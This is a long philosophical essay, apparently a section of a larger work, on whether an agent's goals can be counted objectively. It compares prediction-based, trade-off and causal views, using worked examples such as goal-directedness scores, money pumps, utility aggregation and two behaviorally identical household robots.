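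Every teleo-environment has one success event, so every reading includes only one goal. This is a convention of the framework, since "the house is dry and the robot is still running on Friday" counts as a single event. McGregor and colleagues leave multiple goals to future work, as well as any way of ranking readings by how natural they are. They also see their result as a challenge to the kind of test Orseau and colleagues proposed, because if all systems fit some goal, behavior alone can't show which ones are agents. The balloon test avoids this problem by limiting the goals and weighting the explanations in advance.

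### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a score on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps predict its behavior. An observer proposes a utility function. For every possible level of success at pursuing it, the method considers a model that behaves as randomly as that level allows. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the real system's choices than random guessing does.

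Suppose a mouse chooses between an arm of a maze with cheese in it and an empty arm, and goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and an empty arm 0, the model mouse chooses cheese with probability

P(cheese) = e^β / (e^β + 1),

where β represents competence. At β = 0 the model tosses a coin, and as β grows it almost never misses. The best fit is at β = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model also chooses cheese 90 percent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. For random guessing the figure is −ln 2 = −0.693. The score is the difference, ln 2 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. A mouse that never missed would score 0.693, and one that chose at random would score 0.

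Suppose the mouse is also put in a separate maze, where it goes to water over an empty arm 90 percent of the time. As an account of both choices, "it wants cheese" still scores 0.368, because it predicts the water choice no better than chance. A utility function that adds the value of cheese to the value of water predicts both choices and scores 0.736. But attributing two separate goals to the mouse and adding their scores also gives 0.736. Including water therefore improves the score, but the score gives no reason to count cheese and water as one goal rather than two, or the reverse.

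The sum doesn't always do better than its parts. If the mouse finds the water only 60 percent of the time, a single β has to serve for both mazes, and the best compromise predicts 75 percent in each. The equal-weight sum then scores less than cheese alone:

| Success with water | Cheese alone | Cheese plus water, equal weights | Cheese plus water, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
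| 60% | 0.368 | 0.262 | 0.388 |

This doesn't establish that cheese and water are separate goals, because an observer who is free to choose the weights can restore the sum's lead by making water worth a bit less than a fifth as much as cheese. That lower weight could mean that the mouse cares less about water, or that it wants water just as much but is worse at finding it. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Everitt and colleagues that could help tell these apart. It estimates what a system is able to do, then compares the system's behavior with the best that those abilities allow.

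A predictive score can favor a narrower goal than the one that shaped the system. MacDermott and colleagues ran a small experiment in a grid with a cliff, where agents were rewarded for reaching any square in a goal region. As the researchers enlarged the region, the score for "reach the region" fell, because more policies would have done well by accident, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest squares of the region, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted their movements better than the goal the researchers had given them.

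This view also makes it hard to tell means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect some outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high on the intermediate outcome. Suppose the robot's movements affect how long it keeps running only through whether the charger is intact. Then its behavior will fit the goal of keeping the charger intact for its own sake at least as well as it fits the goal of continuing to run. An observer who counted every high-scoring outcome as a goal would count both.

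### Missing cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard object to this measure with two variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze has no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one trying to get some. They conclude that the definition, unqualified, makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

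If the utility depends only on getting cheese or ending up in the black hole, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a score of zero in both cases. No choice affects that utility, so the only model available is the random one, which can't do better than random guessing. They state the general principle that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this reply for the missing cheese and answer that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get there, so a zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.

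That is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They describe the score as a measure of the evidence that behavior provides, and warn that an agent may have goals its behavior gives no evidence of. For example, watching a mouse in a maze without cheese is a poor way to find out whether it likes cheese, and adding cheese to the maze would make the test more informative.

The black hole is a harder case because the answer depends on what the observer records. If the record includes only whether the mouse fell in, the score is zero. If it also includes which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for the goal of falling in from the left. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the choice of variables as a limitation. At the extreme, if the record includes the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets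 the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They avoid this by leaving actions out of the record, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

### Whether simplicity can settle the count

A penalty for complexity is an obvious addition to the prediction view. When two groupings predict equally well, we would choose the simpler one, as scientists often do with theories.

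In the previous section, the invented word "splarge" made two goals look like one. Dennett discusses a similar trick with the pictures, which one could name "A" to "F" and then transmit by sending a single letter. But a general system would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and the longest names would be as long as the list of dots. By the same reasoning, a description that uses "splarge" should count the definition as part of its length. For a fair comparison, both family members can define their terms from "stray water" and "power threat", so that one writes a single goal with an "or" in it and the other writes two goals.

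Suppose two languages differ only in how many bits they use for "or" and for the marker that starts a new goal. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Marker for a new goal | 6 | 3 |
| "or" | 3 | 6 |
| "stray water" | 12 | 12 |
| "power threat" | 12 | 12 |
| **One goal: water or power threats** | 6 + 12 + 3 + 12 = 33 | 3 + 12 + 6 + 12 = 33 |
| **Two goals: water; power threats** | 6 + 12 + 6 + 12 = 36 | 3 + 12 + 3 + 12 = 30 |

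The robot has one goal in language A and two in language B. The number depends only on whether "or" has a shorter code than the marker for a new goal, which has nothing to do with the robot.

The usual response to such examples is the invariance theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant *c* such that

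|*K_A*(*x*) − *K_B*(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every object *x*.

This is because one can write an interpreter for language B in language A and put it in front of any program written in B. The interpreter is the same length however long the program is.

The theorem limits how much the length of one description can change between two languages, but choosing between groupings means comparing the lengths of two descriptions. A change of language could lengthen one by *c* and shorten the other by *c*, so the difference can shift by up to 2*c*. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the shorter grouping is guaranteed to stay shorter in the other language only if it is shorter by more than 1,000 bits. The difference in the table is three bits. There is also no general upper limit on *c*, because one can always design a language that needs a longer interpreter.

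This is good enough for some comparisons. Describing a separate habit for every line of the printout could take millions of bits, more than any ordinary change of language could offset. Dennett's test of whether there is a pattern at all is therefore fairly robust to such changes, but the choice between one goal and two is not.

More evidence doesn't help either. Orseau and colleagues point out that the bias from a choice of language quickly disappears as an observer sees more behavior. This happens because rival hypotheses make different predictions, so the evidence counts against the wrong ones. But the hypothesis of one goal with an "or" and the hypothesis of two goals without it always make the same predictions, so no amount of evidence can remove the initial three-bit difference between them.

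### Splitting behavior into wants and competence

Relying on simplicity has a deeper problem. The mouse that rarely found water might have been indifferent to it or bad at finding it, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They explain a policy π with a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, as the family does from its printout.

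Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one can always find a planner that connects them. The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that make trouble for it:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The agent's reward function is the 0/1 construction again, and its planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
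- The agent gets a reward of −1 for each action that π prescribes, and its planner always takes the worst option available.

On these accounts, the robot has no goal, one goal, or one goal that it works against at every step. All three are about as simple as an explanation of the policy can be. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair reproduces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few more lines of code are enough to construct each of the three pairs from π. This holds for any language in which those lines are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it still holds for some measures of complexity that also penalize running time.

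They also show that simplicity can't be used to distinguish an explanation from its reverse. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with the policy, so are a reversed reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The behavior is the same and the description is only slightly longer. The explanation that a robot wants a dry house and is good at keeping it dry is about as simple as the explanation that it wants a flood and always does whatever is least likely to cause one.

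Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for humans, the sensible explanation is more complicated than the three odd ones, but the proofs don't show this. The two argue that a sensible account of a person has to specify many biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The conjecture is plausible for humans but less obviously true of a household robot. But even if the sensible explanation were just as simple as the others, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

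Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they call normative assumptions. The intentional stance already includes some, since Dennett tells the observer to assume rationality and to attribute the desires that the system ought to have. This excludes the robot that fails perfectly at causing floods. So the theorem doesn't refute the stance, but it shows that the stance needs the assumption of rationality and that observers can't get that assumption from the behavior. They can defend it fairly well for animals, since an animal that consistently worked against its own survival would leave few descendants, but they have less basis for it with an unfamiliar machine.

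### Predicting new cases

The prediction view's best reply is that all these ties arise because the observer already knows everything the system will do. Someone who has read a robot's printout doesn't need to predict its behavior. Real observers choose a grouping after seeing a little of the system's behavior and find out later whether it was right.

Someone who proposed the two-goal grouping before the leak and the chewed lamp cable would have been right about both. A 0/1 function for the episodes so far would not have helped to predict either, because it has no values for cases that nobody has entered. The planner that produces the policy whatever the reward has the same problem. Both explanations fit the past as well as any other, but they can cover a new case only after its outcome is known.

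MacDermott and colleagues make the related suggestion that a true goal may be one that continues to predict behavior when circumstances change, while a spurious one predicts it only in the circumstances where the observer first noticed it. For example, a mouse that has always found its cheese on the left may want cheese or may just go left, and both accounts predict its behavior equally well until someone moves the cheese. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of agency along similar lines. *Discovering Agents*, a post on the definition, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas an agent trying to reduce the flow would adapt.

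This gives the prediction view an objective way to rank groupings, because whether a prediction about the leak was right doesn't depend on the observer. If someone with an unusual vocabulary had correctly predicted what the robot would do, their grouping would deserve the same credit as anyone else's.

But new cases don't resolve every tie. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and believe that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, because he looks confident, that he has the better cards. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards might distinguish these explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who judge each other this way are already making many normative assumptions. A committed skeptic could say that Alice wants to lose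 and is bad at losing. This predicts the same moves as the ordinary explanation, even in new games, so the observer has to reject it on other grounds.

The same is true of "one goal with two parts" and "two separate goals", since they also make the same predictions about new cases. A supporter of the prediction view can reply that there is then no fact about which description is correct. The supporter would be accepting that the number of goals depends on the observer, but very little else of the observer view. Observers could choose only between descriptions that agree about everything the robot will do, which excludes "it prevents damage" because it predicts different behavior.

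## The view that consistent trade-offs make several ends one goal

On the trade-off view, the robot's ends make up one goal if it trades them off at consistent rates when it can't have everything it wants, so that no series of choices leaves it with less of one thing it wants and no more of any other. This is true whether the family describes the robot as having one goal with two parts or two separate goals. The ends can also be very different. Someone who cares about both their garden and the survival of whales can have one goal, provided that they don't give up an afternoon's gardening to raise $10 for whales on Monday and then refuse to do the same for $100 on Tuesday.

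### How an agent loses two bagels a day

Suppose an agent likes bagels and reading, and both it and its housemate have chores to do. Every morning it gives the housemate 3 bagels to do an hour of the agent's chores, and spends that hour reading. Every evening it gives up an hour of reading to do the housemate's chores in return for 1 bagel. By bedtime it has read for as long as it would have without the trades, but it has two fewer bagels.

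One might think that its rate had simply changed during the day, since people value bagels less when they have plenty. That can't explain the loss. Say the agent starts with 10 bagels and 2 hours of reading, and write *U*(*b*, *h*) for the utility of *b* bagels and *h* hours. If it makes both trades because it likes the results at least as well, then

*U*(7, 3) ≥ *U*(10, 2) and *U*(8, 2) ≥ *U*(7, 3), so *U*(8, 2) ≥ *U*(10, 2).

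But the agent prefers 10 bagels to 8. No utility function over bagels and hours that increases with bagels can account for both trades, even if the exchange rate between them depends on how much of each the agent has.

An agent with the utility function *b* + 2*h* would turn down both offers. It gives at most 2 bagels for an hour and parts with an hour only for at least 2 bagels, so nobody can take its bagels by trading hours back and forth with it.

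An agent can get less of what it wants even if nobody exploits it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving. They won't get as far in any direction as either would alone.

### What coherence theorems prove

The usual example of such a loss, which AI Impacts also gives, is an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. It will pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, which leaves it with an apple again and less money. People call this a money pump. Many writers on AI have concluded that an agent that avoids all such losses must be maximizing expected utility. If so, every such agent would have a single utility function and, on the trade-off view, a single goal.

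The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes this. The best-known candidate is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that give each outcome some probability. One can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
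- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixtures of X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

None of this is about losses. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, is about strategies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments are attempts to derive the axioms from the losses an agent would suffer by violating them, but they require further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

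Thornley mainly challenges completeness. A second agent might prefer an hour of reading to anything less than 1 bagel, and anything more than 3 bagels to the hour, but have no preference between the hour and any amount from 1 to 3 bagels. It isn't indifferent between the hour and 2 bagels, because then it would prefer 2½ bagels to the hour, and it doesn't. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

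Such an agent might swap 2 bagels for an hour of reading, then swap the hour for 1½ bagels. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has lost half a bagel. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down 2 bagels, it won't accept 1½. Thornley argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, and never makes it act against its preferences if those are transitive and it can foresee the offers and plan ahead. If the agent instead traded only for things it prefers, it would also avoid the loss, but it would miss some gains, such as getting from 2 bagels to 2½ by way of an hour of reading.

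One can prove a weaker result. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of trades can take its money and leave it with what it started with, then its preferences contain no cycles. But an agent with a price for every swap has already settled the rates at which it would trade one end for another, and whether it has done so is the point in dispute.

The first agent's losses therefore show that it doesn't trade bagels and hours consistently, but an agent can avoid losses without having a single utility function. Katja Grace and Richard Ngo have debated whether losses would push a real system toward consistency. The answer depends on what shapes the system.

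### Adding several ends together

For agents that satisfy the four axioms, a theorem about societies gives the trade-off view better support. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) related a society's preferences to those of its members. The essay *A fungibility theorem* applies a theorem of this kind to one agent's values, with each value in the place of a person.

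Let *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ be utility functions for the agent's separate ends, and let *U* be the utility function for its overall choices. The theorem has two conditions. Each end, and the agent as a whole, must rank lotteries by expected utility. And if two lotteries are equally good for every end, the agent must be indifferent between them. Then

*U* = θ₁*u*₁ + … + θₙ*u*ₙ + γ

for some fixed weights θ and a constant γ. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, add that none of the weights need be negative if the agent also likes a lottery at least as much as another whenever it is at least as good for every end.

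Under the second condition, the agent's evaluation of a lottery depends only on the lottery's expected score for each end. If one lottery has expected scores of (4, 0) and another has (0, 4), choosing between them with a fair coin gives (2, 2). Because the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, its value for (2, 2) must be halfway between its values for the other two. The same holds for every mixture of lotteries, and only a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant has this property.

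An agent with the utility function *b* + 2*h* could be pursuing bagels and reading as separate goals and trading them off consistently, or pursuing the single quantity *b* + 2*h*. It would make the same choices in either case, even between gambles.

The theorem guarantees that weights exist, but the separate ends don't determine what they are, just as the robot's separate goals for rain and the dog didn't. The rate of 2 bagels an hour is a further fact about the agent.

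Real agents will satisfy the conditions only roughly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that small violations change the result only slightly. If an agent violates the conditions linking its overall preferences to its ends by at most ε, its utility function is never further than ε/2 from a weighted sum.

However, a perfectly consistent agent can violate the second condition by a wide margin. For example, someone might enjoy a bagel and a book only when they have both. One coin toss gives them both or neither, and another gives them just the bagel or just the book. Each toss gives a one-half chance of a bagel and a one-half chance of a book, so the two tosses serve an end that concerns only bagels, or only books, equally well. But the person prefers the first toss, because only that one can give them both. Their utility function is a product, which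 no weighted sum of a bagel end and a book end can reproduce.

So choices between gambles can sometimes show that an agent doesn't value two proposed ends independently. An observer could still treat the total value as a sum by listing "a bagel with a book" as a separate end, so the test's result depends on which ends the observer lists.

A more basic doubt is whether agents have stable rates at all. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, imagines someone who wants both income and love and cannot meaningfully convert one into the other. This person still makes choices, and an economist could infer a rate from each one. But Edmonds points out that using that rate to explain the same choice is circular unless it also predicts other choices. Chess players, for example, weigh the number of pieces, control of the centre and time left on the clock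 differently depending on the position and the opponent.

The chess example is a weaker objection to the trade-off view than it seems, because a player wants pieces and central squares mainly as means to winning. A player who always pursued the best chance of winning would value a knight more in positions where it helped more. The trade-off view requires consistent rates only between things that the agent wants for their own sake. But it needs some way to tell which things those are, and income and love are less clearly means to something else than knights are.

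Even with consistent rates, ends can conflict, as the robot's do when the rain starts just as the dog reaches the charger. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009) writes in *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* that such conflicts make a set of goals less coherent and are especially troublesome when there are no clear principles for setting priorities. A fixed rate is such a principle, so it makes the conflict manageable without removing it.

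### Counting goals when some rates are unsettled

The agent with the preferential gap has no single rate for trading bagels against hours, but its preferences can still be represented by a set of utility functions if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms other than completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. The agent then likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. If two of the functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders, the agent prefers neither. Danan and colleagues credit this result to Shapley and Baucells in 1998 and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in 2004.

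For this agent, two functions are enough: *b* + *h*, where an hour is worth 1 bagel, and *b* + 3*h*, where it is worth 3. Trading half a bagel for an hour is an improvement on both. Trading 2 bagels for an hour is a loss of 1 on the first function and a gain of 1 on the second, so the agent has no preference.

We can't conclude that the agent has two goals by counting the functions, because many different sets of functions represent the same preferences. Adding *b* + 2*h* to the set changes nothing, because it is the average of the other two and ranks one option at least as high as another whenever they both do. Doubling one of the functions also changes nothing. Every set that represents these preferences generates the same *cone*, which contains every sum of the set's functions with weights of zero or more (along with constants and limits of such sums). If we plot *b* + *h* as the point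 (1, 1) and *b* + 3*h* as (1, 3), the cone is the wedge between the two lines that run from the origin through these points.

The smallest number of functions that generates the cone seems to be an objective count, since a wedge has two edges no matter who observes it. This count has an advantage over counting the "or"s in a description, because it doesn't depend on whether a language has a short word for "stray water or a threat to the robot's power". By this count, an agent with settled trade-off rates has one goal, however many things it wants.

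Yet for other agents the number is a poor count of goals. Suppose an agent also likes walks, and an hour of reading and a walk can each be worth anywhere from 1 to 3 bagels, independently of each other. Generating its cone takes four functions, one for each combination of the extreme rates:

| | Walk worth 1 bagel | Walk worth 3 bagels |
|---|---|---|
| **Hour worth 1 bagel** | *b* + *h* + *w* | *b* + *h* + 3*w* |
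| **Hour worth 3 bagels** | *b* + 3*h* + *w* | *b* + 3*h* + 3*w* |

The agent wants three things, and it would be strange to say that it has four goals. With ten such goods besides bagels, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. If the permitted rates formed a disc instead of a square, no finite number of functions would be enough. Danan and colleagues mention that a further axiom is needed to guarantee a finite list.

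The number of *independent* functions, meaning those that can't be made by adding or subtracting multiples of the others, is a better candidate. For the agent with the four functions, it is three. If the agent settled on a rate of 2 bagels for a walk but left reading open, the number would fall to two, as though bagels and walks had merged into one goal and reading had stayed separate. This fits the trade-off view well. But the number doesn't identify which goals the agent has, since any two independent functions built from the same pair would work equally well.

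Both counts also depend on which outcomes the observer distinguishes. Listing plain and sesame bagels separately makes no difference if the agent swaps them one for one. If it has no settled rate between them, listing them separately adds an independent function. The dependence seems harmless in this case, because the agent's own preferences determine whether the extra detail matters. It becomes a problem when the list of outcomes includes whole histories, because the 0/1 function then represents the agent's entire policy, including every trade it declines, and both counts fall to one.

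### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar point about much more ordinary descriptions. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argues that the idea of judging choices consistent or inconsistent purely by comparing them with each other is "essentially confused". Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss an example in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A dinner guest can take the last apple from a basket or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. With two apples in the basket, the guest would have taken one. This violates the standard conditions for consistent choice, under which adding a second apple shouldn't reverse the guest's choice between the first apple and nothing. But the guest's choices make sense, because the guest wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one.

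Options can also convey information. Sen imagines someone who would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The second offer reveals that people take cocaine at the house, so having tea there is not quite the same option as before.

Bossert and Suzumura try to preserve consistency by listing which options a norm forbids in which situations and requiring the person to choose consistently among the rest. The guest's choices pass this test because the norm forbids taking the last apple. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend arbitrary norms, but their formal test puts hardly any limit on what the norms can be. If a norm forbade everything except what the person actually chose, any pattern of choices would pass.

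The same move explains the first agent's loss of bagels. If outcomes are described by time of day, the agent pays 3 bagels for an hour of *morning* reading and gives up an hour of *evening* reading for 1 bagel. It may be more alert in the morning than in the evening. If a morning hour is worth 4 bagels to it and an evening hour is worth half a bagel, it gains 4 − 3 = 1 from the first trade and 1 − ½ = ½ from the second. Its rates among these three goods are consistent, though its rates between reading and bagels had seemed inconsistent.

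This description has a testable consequence. If the agent values morning hours highly enough to make both trades, it should also accept a single deal in which it gives up 2 bagels to move an hour of reading from the evening to the morning, because the result is the same. If it refuses, time of day doesn't explain its behavior. An observer could respond by distinguishing hours that come in single deals from hours that come in separate trades, but would then be adding a new distinction every time the description failed.

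*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) gives an extreme case of the problem, in which an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, the agent may just like travelling in a circle. Restricting outcomes to snapshots of the world helps less than one would expect, because the agent never returns to quite the same state. It is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. The essay concludes that the trip counts as incoherent only if we sort outcomes by the features humans consider important.

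### Broome's limit on redescription

The philosopher John Broome looked for a principle to decide which distinctions are legitimate. His best-known example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the only options are home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle. The cycle disappears if we count staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, which he ranks last, as a different option from staying at home when the alternative is Rome, which he ranks first.

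That seems a reasonable account of Maurice, but the same method removes every cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can treat A when the alternative is B and A when the alternative is C as different outcomes, and put one at each end of the ranking. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor, Herb, who wants only a good return but has a cycle of preferences among Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen shares because of peculiar feelings about particular pairings. Splitting Fiat into two outcomes makes Herb consistent as well. If observers may split outcomes without limit, no choices are inconsistent, and every agent has one goal under the trade-off view.

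Seeing who loses money doesn't settle the matter either. A trader could charge Maurice a small fee to go to Rome instead of mountaineering, another to stay at home instead of going to Rome, and a third to go mountaineering after all. Maurice would be poorer, even though his redescribed preferences contain no cycle. Broome replies that the trader, by offering mountaineering again, has turned an innocent stay at home into a cowardly one, which he compares to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović disagrees, since the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and argues that money pumps show a fault only if we describe goods coarsely, as things that people can exchange. The agent that trades reading time has two fewer bagels however we describe its choices, but whether it wasted them or exchanged them for a better hour depends on the description.

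Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An equivalent version allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent otherwise. Cowardice and being too sleepy to enjoy a book would probably pass this test, but being on sale next to a Volkswagen would not. If what the agent would give up for an hour of reading depended on whether the date was odd or even, the agent would count as losing bagels, not as having refined tastes.

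Broome directed this argument at people who follow David Hume in holding that no single preference is irrational. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold only this view, from moderate ones, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable because it rules out no combination of practical preferences without a limit on redescription, and setting one requires judging that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves.

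The trade-off view faces the same choice. Unless it limits which differences count, it doesn't constrain the number of goals. If it adopts Broome's limit, the number depends on what it is rational to care about, and an observer deciding whether odd dates matter will naturally consult their own values. Broome wouldn't accept that this makes the answer subjective, because on his account a difference counts when it affects how good an outcome is, and people can be wrong about that. If there are facts about goodness, they could fix a privileged grouping. It would still be odd for the number of a robot's goals to depend on facts that had no influence on the robot.

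The limit is also hard to apply. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would stay home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant way, we would already need to know whether Maurice can reasonably treat it as a different outcome. With people, we can at least draw on shared experience of feeling silly, but it is much less clear what a household robot could reasonably prefer.

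An alternative is to use the agent's own concerns to decide. Sen argues that judgments of consistency need something external to choice, and his examples include the chooser's objectives and values. The guest's good manners are also the guest's own concern. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, holds that a proper description of a decision already includes everything that matters to the agent, and that a separate theory must find that description. This division of labor is sensible for someone making their own decision, but an observer trying to discover a robot's goals doesn't yet know what matters to it.

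The philosopher James Dreier proposed a test that relies more on the agent. If Maurice distinguishes two ways of staying at home, he should be able to compare each with mountaineering, including the one he could never choose in place of mountaineering. Mamou objects that a woman could have the same cycle for a different reason, because she gets homesick in Rome only when she could have stayed at home. She might fail the test although her preferences make sense. Filipović objects that Herb could pass it, since his feelings about Fiat and Volkswagen might be stable.

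Herb's case is much more of a problem for a theory of rationality than for counting goals, because someone can have a single, silly goal. The redescription is justified if it correctly predicts what Herb will do with offers nobody has made yet, just as a grouping is justified if it predicts what the robot will do about a leak. The best version of the trade-off view therefore takes its limit from the prediction view, and allows a distinction between outcomes only when it helps to predict new choices.

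This leaves the time of day as a possible explanation for the bagel trades. An agent that accepts the single deal may compare morning and evening reading on one scale. Or it may have a morning exchange rate and an evening one that developed separately, and consult both to decide on the deal. The two agents could make the same choices, so anyone who thinks only the first has a single goal has to look at how an agent arrives at its exchange rates.

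## The view that internal causes or history fix the grouping

On the causal view, the printout can't settle how many goals the robot has, because it leaves out what makes the robot act as it does. Some supporters look to the robot's present mechanisms and others to its history, and the two approaches can lead to different answers about the same robot.

### Two robots with the same printout

Suppose the manufacturer sells two models. The rule robot stores one rule for water coming in from outside, one for water escaping from taps and pipes, and one for anything that threatens its power supply. Each rule pairs triggers with movements, and a priority list determines what the robot does when two rules apply at once. The robot doesn't predict what a movement will achieve. The planner instead stores a single standard, a formula that scores possible futures by how much stray water they contain and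 how long the robot keeps running. Before each movement, it predicts the results of several options and picks the one with the highest score.

The engineers then compared the models on every line of the printout and added an exception to the rule robot's rules wherever the two differed. The models now have the same policy, so both mop up the leak and ignore the lamp cable. Someone who thinks that internal causes fix the grouping will say that the planner has one goal and the rule robot has three (or none, if following a rule isn't the same as having a goal), even though nobody could discover this by watching them.

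Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that such a hidden difference can matter to whether a machine thinks. His target was the idea that being intelligent is just being able to respond sensibly to anything someone might say. Imagine that programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party's replies all make sense. Each time a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies would always be sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

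Nobody could build this machine by any ordinary method. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the argument needs only a logically possible machine, because it attacks a claim about what intelligence *is*. The argument also extends to robots. If a robot's senses register only a limited amount of detail, it can receive only finitely many sequences of input in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. The printout for the family's robot is already such a list, so a lookup robot could store it and find its next movement there.

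*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of the talking machine's linguistic behavior counts against it, not the nature of its internal processes. A similar reply seems unable to distinguish the planner from the rule robot, since they make the same movements and neither talks.

But Block's argument is about whether a system thinks at all. If it succeeds, it refutes the general principle that internal processes never matter once behavior is the same, but it doesn't show that they affect the number of goals. Block also accepts that many internal differences are unimportant. If Martians behaved like us but had different psychological mechanisms, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Similarly, a planner that stores its standard in binary presumably has as many goals as one that stores it in decimal. So supporters of the causal view have to explain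 which internal differences affect the number of goals.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers the related question of what goal-directed processes in living things might have in common. Okasha suggests that a system could have an inner state that represents the goal, compare that goal with the actual state of things, and act to reduce the difference. The planner does something like this, but the rule robot contains nothing that represents a dry house. Okasha doubts that this account covers every biological process people call goal-directed, such as a tadpole's growth into a frog, but thinks it more promising than looking for something the processes have in common in their behavior.

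The behavior of real animals can mislead observers about its causes. *Portia* spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and they seem to scan the ground before setting off. According to experiments that Okasha describes, they follow a rule of thumb about which way to turn, based on whether horizontal lines are in view, although they appear to be planning a route.

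The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that we usually decide whether something has a goal without looking inside it. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Even if the family never opens the robot's case, there is still a fact about what is in it.

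### The preferences an agent actually has

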